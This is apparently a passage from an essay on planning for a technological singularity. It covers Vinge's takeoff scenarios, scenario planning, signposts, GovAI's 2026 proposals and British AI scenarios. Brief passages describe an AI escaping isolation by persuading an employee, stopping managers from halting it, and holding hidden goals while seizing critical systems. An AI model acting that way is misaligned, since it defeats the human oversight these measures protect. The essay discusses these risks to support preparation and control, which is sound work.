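Superintelligence could occur without the other two if machines took two centuries to surpass people and explained themselves at every step. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot learn about the posthuman world, not just that they know little about it now. He argued that if it were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell what effect any present action would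 have.

This argument shows that Vinge contradicts himself. It doesn't prove that life after superhuman intelligence is predictable, because the world could be unpredictable however inconvenient that is. But he hoped for a soft takeoff and recommended public research into intelligence amplification, and both make sense only if some actions make a good outcome more likely. Choosing between actions doesn't require much knowledge of the future. Someone who knows that people have a 60 per cent chance of surviving with one AI design and a 50 per cent chance with another can choose between them, even if they can't imagine anything else about the world that follows.

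Bostrom also predicted that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what those minds value. A superintelligence would then have the power to make the world fit its values. Under his "track hypothesis", the world can follow a limited number of tracks, one for each value that influential people might plausibly hold at the time. Once on a track, it moves towards whatever arrangement of matter serves that value best. Someone who knew the value could predict the outcome without following the mind's reasoning, just as a beginner can safely predict that a chess program will win without being able to predict its next move.

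The prediction depends on the superintelligence having the values its makers intended. Bostrom acknowledged that the makers might make a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to fill the universe with park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one. In the same debate, Yudkowsky wanted an AI with no imposed goals, because he expected it to work out the ultimate good for itself. If he had been right, knowing the makers' values would not have helped anyone predict what the AI would do. Bostrom thought it a mistake to expect intelligence to lead to worthy goals by itself, and Yudkowsky later agreed that the programmers have to supply the right ones.

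Knowing the makers' values would be extremely useful to a planner, since those values bear directly on how posthumans would treat people. But developers in 2026 still can't reliably give an AI the values they choose, so the values a company wants its AI to have are only weak evidence about where a takeoff would lead.

Bostrom's other main prediction was that a superintelligence would expand into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction depends less on the superintelligence's values, because matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose, as he argued more fully in *Superintelligence*. It conflicts with Vinge's explanation for Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other intelligent life. Vinge had suggested to Kelly that other civilisations become too weird for anyone to interact with. If they expanded as Bostrom expects,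 astronomers ought to see some trace of them, unless they are extremely rare or very far away. In 1998 Vinge thought that self-destruction would explain the paradox better than the singularity does.

Even if Bostrom is right about expansion, his prediction is of little use to a planner. Posthumans travelling at half the speed of light would reach the nearest star in about eight and a half years, but the prediction doesn't establish whether anyone on Earth would still be alive when they left.

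### Hanson on understanding smarter minds

Hanson disputed the goldfish analogy, which assumes that no creature can understand those far more intelligent than itself. He thought the important difference was between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that can't. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, so humans can't judge their own prospects from its failure. Humans have general language and sciences of the mind, and Hanson saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain a posthuman's concepts to them. He also pointed out that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one of them.

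Damien Sullivan went further and compared human minds to universal computers, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. On this view, posthumans would differ from people as a new processor differs from an old one. They would be beyond human understanding only if they differed from us as a computer differs from a wristwatch, and Sullivan saw no evidence that anything is above us in that way.

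"Enough time and memory" is a demanding condition. If the full explanation of a posthuman plan ran to a million pages, someone reading fifty pages a day would need 55 years to finish it. A thousand people could divide the reading and finish in twenty days, but someone would still have to combine what each of them had understood.

Hanson's argument also concerns understanding, which is easier than prediction. A patient teacher could have explained a telephone network to an intelligent Roman, though no Roman foresaw one. Hanson gives good reasons to think that people could understand much of a posthuman world if its inhabitants were willing to explain it, but this is little help to a planner who has to act before that world exists.

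Hanson also objected on practical grounds that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept clever people from thinking past a certain point. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared it to Christians ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". Some of Vinge's fans regularly scolded others for trying to analyse the posthuman world, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and increasingly found a more sober picture plausible. In this picture, the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind but have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by a vast society of unconscious processes. A person could probably talk to such a being and follow its decisions, though perhaps neither of them could trace all the reasons for them.

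On 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable".

Ten years later, Hanson tried to describe such a world in an essay on the economics of the singularity. On his blog, he quoted Vinge's verdict that the essay had "spectacular insights" and avoided much of the distracting weirdness, but that weirdness "necessarily leaks into the latter part". Economists can say a good deal about wages and prices as long as separate agents own things and trade with one another. It is much less clear how to apply economics to minds that merge and split, so Hanson's reply is weaker against Vinge's argument about the self than against his goldfish analogy.

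### Butterflies and theorems

Hal Finney supposed, for the sake of argument, that humans would be like insects to posthumans. Insects probably understand nothing, so he asked whether an insect's simple built-in model of the world still works around people. He thought it worked reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and some humans do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around people without understanding what people are doing. Finney concluded that humans might predict some posthuman behaviour at a level simple enough to grasp.

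His example refutes the claim that a much greater mind must be completely unpredictable. But fleeing from large animals, which can save a butterfly from the child with the net, doesn't help when a farmer ploughs up the meadow, which can destroy the whole colony. The butterfly's model includes nothing like a plough. Insects also got their instincts through many generations of selection, and humans would meet posthumans without any such history.

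The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that predicting something doesn't require certainty. Nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the American presidential election of 1996, but the evidence justified a high probability. People could at least start predicting the posthuman world by ruling things out. Physics very probably forbids signals faster than light. In 1982, physicists noticed that quantum mechanics also forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only facts that had been available since the 1920s, so people may find more such limits without new physics.

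Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a circuit so large that the problem can include only a short description of how to build it. He wrote that computer scientists had proved neither ordinary nor quantum computers could solve it efficiently, but the proof available in 1998 covered only ordinary computers.

The distinction matters because a superhuman mathematician would be bound only by limits that someone has proved. Around 1960, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers must take about n² steps. A student, Anatoly Karatsuba, heard him and found a faster method within about a week.

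Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that humans could state and measure would be attainable, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would not be. Nielsen wasn't sure, though, that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which matter far more to a planner than quantum copying does.

He also doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily compete with people, since they might want a niche that humans hardly use. Vinge agreed that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but added that, unfortunately, "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck on Earth. It would be especially useful to know whether posthumans will want what humans need, but no theorem settles that question.

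### The run-up and the aftermath

In 2010 Vinge thought people had learned nothing more about what the world would be like after the singularity, because the leading minds in that world would be beyond human understanding. He said that whether they knew more about the run-up "should be a more tractable question", and his answer was "maybe 'yes'".

Vinge had good reason to separate the run-up to superhuman intelligence from what comes after it. During the run-up, people and companies still make most of the important decisions, and other people understand their motives. There is also plenty to observe, since by his count the various routes to the singularity involved hundreds of thousands of serious researchers. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes. The AI Futures Project changed its dates within months when new measurements came in, but nobody can correct a forecast about posthuman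 society until such a society exists.

This explains why Vinge classified transitions and left their outcomes open. He distinguished hard from soft takeoffs mainly by how long they last, which people can measure without understanding what the new minds are thinking. In the 1998 debate, the novelist David Brin had classified outcomes as a higher and more knowledgeable society, self-destruction, or a retreat to a more traditional way of life. To place a singularity in Brin's scheme, someone would have to know how it turns out. Vinge replied that his own singularity belonged under the first outcome but did not rule out the destruction of humanity as a side effect.

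Vinge's scheme avoids the difficulty of foreseeing life after superhuman intelligence only when it is used to classify scenarios. His belief that a soft takeoff would be safer is a claim about that later life, since it assumes that what people do during the transition will still make a difference afterwards. The mild version of his view on the limits of foresight allows for that assumption. Someone who holds the strong version can still tell a soft takeoff from a hard one, but has no reason to prefer it except for the extra years of ordinary life beforehand.

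## How to plan with three scenarios

Vinge sorted the outcomes "for planning purposes", and he described this planning in his USENIX talk of April 2005. He advised his audience to work out a variety of credible futures instead of trusting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any "single grand projection". They should then watch for symptoms that one of those futures was arriving. Noticing these symptoms would let them take advantage of opportunities or, "maybe", prevent that future altogether.

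Planners call this method scenario planning. Vinge's example was the price of oil, and he credited the founders of the Global Business Network. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, stopped giving managers a single forecast and gave them several scenarios for the oil market. In one of these, the producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. The price did roughly quadruple in the crisis of 1973–74, and people often credit Shell with adjusting faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought about what they would do. The best-known accounts of this work come from Wack and from Peter Schwartz, who later led it, so they may overstate how well the method worked. In 1987 Schwartz helped to found the Global Business Network, a consultancy that taught scenario planning to other companies and to governments. Its founders also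 included Stewart Brand, who later summarised Vinge's talk on futures without a singularity.

Vinge presented four scenarios at USENIX. Three depended on whether the exponential growth of computer hardware collapsed, levelled off or continued until it produced a singularity. The fourth, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", needs only a few more years of better hardware and some "spectacular (and malignant)" software, and Vinge found nothing mysterious about it. It doesn't fit neatly into his 1998 scheme, because a state could use computers to enforce its laws everywhere whether or not a singularity was on the way.

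### What each outcome changes

If there is no singularity, projects that take decades to pay off are worth starting. Vinge said in 2007 that, in that case, planning more than fifty years ahead could have "great practical importance". For example, a reservoir that takes ten years to build and another thirty to repay its cost is a sensible investment if construction stays about as expensive as it is now. But if robots will be able to build one for a tenth of the price fifteen years from now, a government would do better to repair its old reservoir and wait.

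Some long-term projects would waste little money even if a singularity made them pointless. To make space travel cheaper, Vinge suggested that governments or large companies name a price per kilogram to orbit and promise to buy a fixed tonnage each year from anyone who meets that price, so they pay nothing unless somebody succeeds.

In a soft takeoff, people benefit from continuing to watch and adjust. For example, if the takeoff lasts five years and a legislature needs 18 months to adopt a new rule, a rule begun six months into the takeoff comes into force with three years left. That leaves time to find its flaws and amend it once.

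In a hard takeoff, the same rule is useless unless it is already in force. Eighteen months is about 131 times as long as a 100-hour transition. Emergency procedures may also be too slow. European data-protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious breach. With a similar deadline for AI incidents, nearly three quarters of the takeoff could pass before a regulator heard about it. People could rely only on what they had already prepared, such as the goals they had given the AI, the physical isolation of its computers and any emergency powers that officials could use at once.

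For planning purposes, how hard a takeoff is depends on how fast the planner can respond. Vinge would not have called an eight-month takeoff hard, but a legislature that needs 18 months to act can do no more about it than about a four-day one. A laboratory that can stop a training run in an afternoon would have many chances to do so. Planners can therefore improve their position without slowing AI. If a law passed now allows a regulator to halt a project within a day, the regulator can treat an eight-month takeoff as soft.

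### A choice with numbers

Suppose a government can wait, prepare fully now, or monitor AI progress and agree in advance what it will do when certain triggers occur. The table gives each option an invented score from 0 to 10 for how well things turn out. The expected scores assume probabilities of 0.3 for the null scenario, 0.5 for a soft takeoff and 0.2 for a hard takeoff.

| Option | Null | Soft | Hard | Expected score | Largest regret |
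|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Prepare fully now | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Monitor with agreed triggers | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.9 | 2 |

Waiting is best if there is no singularity, because it costs nothing. Full preparation is expensive and may address the wrong problems, but it is the only option that helps much in a hard takeoff. Monitoring costs less than full preparation and lets the government learn before it acts. The expected score for monitoring is 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.9, the highest of the three options.

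Full preparation scores 2 points higher than monitoring in a hard takeoff and 1 point lower otherwise. If *h* is the probability of a hard takeoff, preparation is the better choice when 2*h* is greater than 1 − *h*, or when *h* is above one third. The split of the remaining probability between the null scenario and a soft takeoff doesn't matter, so people who disagree about whether there will be a singularity can still agree on this choice.

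Monitoring comes out ahead only if its triggers are reliable. If they fail, the government has in effect waited, and it scores 5 in a soft takeoff instead of 8. Full preparation becomes the better choice if the triggers fail in more than about 27 per cent of soft takeoffs. Governments often ignore warnings, so the failure rate could easily be that high.

The score of 3 for preparation in a hard takeoff may also be an average of very different outcomes, such as a 30 per cent chance that everything goes well, worth 10, and a 70 per cent chance of disaster, worth 0. If better safety research raised the chance of success to 50 per cent, the score would rise to 5, and preparation would tie with monitoring even though the probability of a hard takeoff was still only 0.2. Finding out whether preparation works can therefore be as useful as finding out how fast the takeoff will be.

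Someone who distrusts the probabilities can compare regrets instead. An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between its score and the best score available in that scenario. In a soft takeoff, waiting scores 5 and the best option, monitoring, scores 8, so waiting has a regret of 3. A cautious planner might choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Preparation and monitoring tie under that rule, because each has a largest regret of 2.

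Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change how it ranks the others. For example, planners might add a crash programme that ruins the economy to guard against a hard takeoff, with scores of 0, 0 and 6. Its largest regret is 10, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score in a hard takeoff from 3 to 6, which increases the largest regret of monitoring to 5 and that of preparation to 3. This breaks the tie in favour of preparation. Ranking options by expected score avoids this problem, but somebody has to estimate the probabilities.

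### Choosing signposts

A planner who monitors AI needs signposts, which are observations chosen in advance because they are more likely in one scenario than in another. Many obvious candidates are ambiguous, including the use of AI in AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see this use as the early stage of Good's feedback loop, while others think it is closer to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

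A planner can use probabilities to work out how much a signpost should change the forecast. Suppose the signpost is AI doing half the work of AI research, with a 20 per cent chance of happening in the null scenario and a 90 per cent chance before either kind of takeoff. If it happens, the example's probabilities change from 30 to about 9 per cent for the null scenario, from 50 to 65 for a soft takeoff and from 20 to 26 for a hard one. This is strong evidence that a singularity is coming, but a soft takeoff is still two and a half times as likely as a hard one.

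To tell a hard takeoff from a soft one, the planner needs a different observation, such as a sharp fall in Ord's generation time, without which growth can't become singular. Suppose it falls to a few days, and that such a fall is five times as likely in a hard takeoff as in a soft one. A hard takeoff would then be about twice as likely as a soft one, well past the point where full preparation is the better choice, but there might be only days left to prepare. The clearest signpost of a hard takeoff is likely to come too late, so a government has to act on earlier, more ambiguous ones.

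| Signpost | What it would indicate | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of AI research with little supervision | some kind of takeoff | companies hand over the easy work first, and each defines "supervision" for itself |
| Models improve faster than their old pace for several releases in a row | some kind of takeoff | developers may tune models to the tests, or the gain may happen only once |
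| The generation time falls from months to days | a hard takeoff | quick loops may soon run out of improvements, while a slow loop can still bring one enormous jump |
| AI finds ways to improve models greatly without long training runs | a hard takeoff becomes possible | the gains may be confined to tasks a computer can check |
| Output per worker rises across the economy for several years | a soft takeoff, or ordinary technical progress | the figures come late, and a takeoff inside a laboratory need not affect them |
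| Progress slows although spending on research rises | the null scenario | researchers may be one new idea away from a breakthrough |
| Companies abandon large AI projects and buy fewer chips | the null scenario | investors may panic for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities |
| AI produces results that work but that experts can't learn to understand | Vinge's singularity has begun | nobody may have tried hard enough to explain them |

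Vinge's own symptoms of the null scenario, such as spectacular software failures and falling demand for better hardware, belong near the bottom of the table. They are easier to observe than a slowdown in research, but also easier to mistake for the effects of an ordinary recession.

A signpost becomes a trigger once people have agreed what they will do when they see it. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggested agreeing on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated 50 per cent of machine learning researchers' labour. They worried that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that anything serious is happening.

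A clear number would help with that, but somebody has to measure it. Anthropic already reports how much of its research AI does with only high-level supervision, but another company might count the same work differently and get a figure half or twice as large. A company that expects tighter rules at 50 per cent also has a reason to count in a way that keeps its figure below that. The trigger therefore needs a shared definition and an outside auditor. It also needs a response that officials can carry out immediately, because a government that only then begins an 18-month legislative process loses most of the benefit of agreeing on the trigger early.

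### The proposals of September 2026

In GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, Alan Chan, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and many other well-known researchers urged governments to prepare for a rapid acceleration of AI progress. As Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic also put their names to it. The proposals would restrict their own companies, which makes the warning more credible, although strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals.

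The paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. According to Olson, it describes a scenario in which a year's advances take weeks. The paper also says that an intelligence explosion is far from certain, because shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it.

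A year's progress in three weeks is about 17 times the old pace. That could still be a soft takeoff by Vinge's definition if the whole transition took years, but it would be far too fast for ordinary legislation. The table shows how the main proposals, which GovAI summarises, would work in each outcome.

| Proposal | No singularity | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside AI companies, and compulsory reports on automation and the pace of progress | show that progress is slowing | give governments time to adjust | help only if auditors can stop work on the spot |
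| Safety requirements for further development | work like ordinary product safety | can become stricter as models improve | must already apply to the model that takes off |
| A speed limit on the growth of AI abilities | never comes into force | spreads the change over more years | could prevent it, if somebody can enforce the limit in time |
| The option to shut down risky experiments | rarely needed | useful | useful if someone can act within hours |
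| Secure sites for AI research, cut off from outside networks | protect trade secrets | useful | work without anyone having to make a decision |
| Agreements between states to slow down, with tools to verify them | remain unused | states can negotiate as the evidence grows | count only if already in force |
| Clear rules about deterrence between states | little effect | reduce the danger of escalation | most valuable, because there is no time for diplomacy |
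| AI that obeys the law, and ways for citizens to contest its misuse | useful | useful | the AI's training counts, but courts are too slow |
| Emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, unemployment or loss of control | useful in other disasters | useful | useful if people have rehearsed them and can still carry them out |

Most of these measures do the most good in a soft takeoff, because auditors and reports produce information that people need time to act on. These measures still make sense as a first priority, because governments can't set a speed limit or agree on triggers without knowing how fast companies are moving.

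Isolated research sites are among the best defences against a hard takeoff. An AI without an outside connection can't take over computers elsewhere or rent more. But the isolation has to be real, and companies have a financial reason to connect their models to customers. An AI might also persuade an employee to take something out of the site for it.

The speed limit is unusual because it might change which outcome happens. In the worked example, a limit that moved 10 percentage points of probability from a hard takeoff to a soft one would raise the expected score of monitoring from 6.9 to 7.6. Perfect knowledge of which scenario was coming would raise it by the same amount, because the government could then choose the best option for that scenario. But a speed limit is hard to write into law. Regulators would need a reliable way to measure a model's ability, and a company might discover that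 it had broken the limit only after training the model. A country that adopted a limit alone could also lose its lead to a country without one.

This is why the proposals include developing tools to verify international agreements before any exist. IFP, an American think tank, also recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. It calls this creating "option value". If two governments decide during a takeoff that they both want to slow down, they may fail because neither can check the other's data centres. Engineers can develop these checks now without either government promising to use them. If the takeoff never comes, the two countries will have wasted a modest research budget.

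Olson quotes the paper's warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins", the "window for action may close". This is true of measures that need new laws or treaties, but less so of steps a company can take by itself, such as stopping an experiment, as long as its managers still notice what is happening and the AI cannot prevent them from acting.

### Problems that can wait for better AI

No government can prepare for everything, and much of the work would be wasted if AI could soon do it better. Some people conclude that we should work only on giving AI the right goals for now and leave everything else until later. They argue that if superintelligent AI does not do what its makers intend, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and if it does, it can solve the remaining problems.

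MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. They think that people searching by hand for new drugs will achieve little of lasting value if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, since it will probably arrive late in the process. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait:

- A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the superintelligence as well.
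- People may set lasting precedents early. Countries are already deciding on norms for autonomous weapons, and a new space treaty might fix the rules for decades.
- Some work takes years however clever the available advice is. Politicians serve fixed terms, treaties need negotiation, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions.
- Rivals may agree to share power only while neither knows who will win.

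To illustrate the last reason, suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race that gives the winner everything. An agreement that guarantees it 20 per cent of the result gives it the same expected share without the risk of ending up with nothing, so a cautious government would prefer to sign. After winning, it would have no reason to sign, because it would have to give up 80 per cent. It would be hard to hold the winner to the agreement, though, because the winner may be strong enough to ignore everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very challenging, but they think AI itself could help.

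How much work can be postponed until AI can help with it depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In the null scenario, there is never a superintelligence to do the postponed work. In a soft takeoff, there may be several years when AI is very useful but not yet beyond human control. If a problem would take people five years and AI makes the work ten times faster, they can solve it in six months. To solve it within a takeoff of 100 hours, they would have to work about 440 times as fast as usual, and someone would still have to put the solution into practice. So the people who most expect a hard takeoff have the least reason to rely on AI's help during it.

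Governments can also make sure AI's help reaches them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that British and American officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. If it takes a year to approve a model for secret documents, a minister in a one-year takeoff will get advice from a model that is a year out of date. Changing the procurement rules is cheap and would be useful in every scenario.

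One of their suggestions is to bring the explosion forward, which they argue could slow its fastest phase. Suppose that AI software can become only a million times more efficient, which is about twenty doublings. If researchers achieve the first thousandfold improvement before AI automates research, only about ten doublings remain for the explosion. That might turn a hard takeoff into a soft one, but it would also bring dangerous systems closer and leave less time to learn how to control them. The plan makes sense only to someone who is fairly sure that software efficiency has a limit and roughly where that limit is.

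MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but their case for preparing doesn't depend on certainty. Much of the preparation would waste little money or effort if it turned out to be unnecessary, and they compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. The comparison fits verification research and emergency plans. It is weaker for a speed limit or a long pause, because either could delay new medicines for everyone even if the danger was never real.

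### More than three boxes

Speed is only one of the things a planner cares about. In the 1998 debate, Mitchell Porter proposed finding the others by collecting every scenario, including those without a singularity, and looking for the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption is turned into a question that forms one axis of a matrix, and each cell is a possible set of answers. Porter liked the empty cells because each one represents a kind of future that nobody has worked out yet.

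Vinge's three outcomes form one axis of a scenario matrix, which grows quickly as planners add more axes. If they also ask whether one group leads or several do, whether people can control the AI, and whether countries cooperate, the matrix has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cells. Nobody can write a useful plan for each one, so planners have to choose which to develop.

The British government has followed almost exactly this procedure. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five important uncertainties and two extreme answers to each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed incoherent, and experts chose five from the 13 that were left. The office didn't publish the set until April 2025, by which time AI had changed a great deal. Its new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), uses six uncertainties and scores each from 1 to 5. A high score for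 distribution means that many companies and countries have leading AI, and a high score for security means that AI is controllable and misuse is limited.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
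| Augmented Growth | continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Takeoff speed leaves out much of what the scores cover. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but in Open Frontier anyone can adapt a powerful model, attackers usually outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of their systems. AI is also equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, yet unemployment stays stable in one and rises to recession levels in the other. A minister responsible for jobs would learn more from comparing those two scenarios than from comparing a hard takeoff with a soft one.

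The British categories don't match Vinge's. In the four scenarios where progress slows or continues, AI has not surpassed people in general by 2030, so Vinge would say the singularity hasn't happened yet. In Take-Off, automated research leads to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all intellectual tasks from 2029 and compresses decades of science into years. This looks like a soft takeoff in Vinge's sense. None of the five scenarios describes a transition within hours or days, so a department that tests its plans against all five still won't have tested them against a hard takeoff.

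Take-Off also combines speed with a bad result. Its AI has hidden goals and has gained control over critical systems while countries race each other. The set contains no takeoff in which people keep control. This is because the office's scenarios assume that the British government does nothing, and policymakers are supposed to work out how to reach something better. In this exercise, which the office calls "backcasting", they describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that rapid progress and loss of control always go together. A planner using Vinge's scheme can avoid this mistake by considering a good and a bad version of each takeoff.

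One scenario can also turn into another. The office thinks a slowdown by 2030 could make institutions more likely to be surprised by a later breakthrough, perhaps from a new design that depends less on scale. What looks like the null scenario for ten years might therefore end in a hard takeoff, especially if companies had already built large data centres that a better design could use. A government that dismantled its monitoring after a few quiet years would be poorly prepared for this.

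*AI National Security Scenarios* covers similar material for a narrower audience. It reports on a workshop where about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, considered key uncertainties and possible futures. Such workshops can be useful even if no participant believes any of the scenarios, because officials find out which decisions they would have to make and who is allowed to make them.

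### Vivid stories and missing probabilities

Max More, who had argued for "a Surge, not a Singularity" in 1998, later worried that the singularity had become too successful as a story. In *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009) he complained that Ray Kurzweil's detailed version had reduced discussion to being for or against it. He instead proposed ten scenarios covering five degrees of change: a retreat to simpler technology, stagnation, steady progress, a surge and a singularity. Each comes in a voluntary and an authoritarian form. For example, a voluntary retreat could happen because people grow tired of complicated lives, while an authoritarian one might follow a world war or the rise of a global theocracy.

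More's scheme divides up the null scenario, which Vinge treats as a single outcome. This helps with long-term planning because stagnation under a dictatorship and steady progress in a democracy call for very different fifty-year investments. But More's scheme puts every singularity at the same level of change, so a planner can't use it to tell whether there will be four days or four years to respond. Which scheme is better therefore depends on the decision being made.

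His worry about vivid stories applies to any detailed scenario, including the British ones. Details make a story easier to imagine and therefore easier to believe, but each one makes it less likely to come true as told. If a story depends on five independent events, each with an 80 per cent chance, the whole story has a 33 per cent chance. A planner can guard against this by asking which parts of the story a decision depends on. For example, isolating a research site from the Internet is useful whether the AI inside it comes from an arms race or an innocent experiment, so a planner can choose to do it without knowing which story is right.

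More also stressed that scenarios are not forecasts. The Government Office for Science likewise gives no likelihoods, arguing that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. That makes some sense, because people can mistake a made-up figure for knowledge, and officials may ignore any future given a low probability.

Yet planners often can't choose between options without giving the scenarios probabilities. They can if one option is at least as good as the others in every scenario, as changing the procurement rules may be. But in the worked example, waiting is best in the null scenario, monitoring is best in a soft takeoff and full preparation is best in a hard one. To choose between monitoring and full preparation, the planner only has to judge whether the probability of a hard takeoff is above or below one in three. A government that accepts the example's scores and chooses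 to monitor has implicitly judged that it is below.
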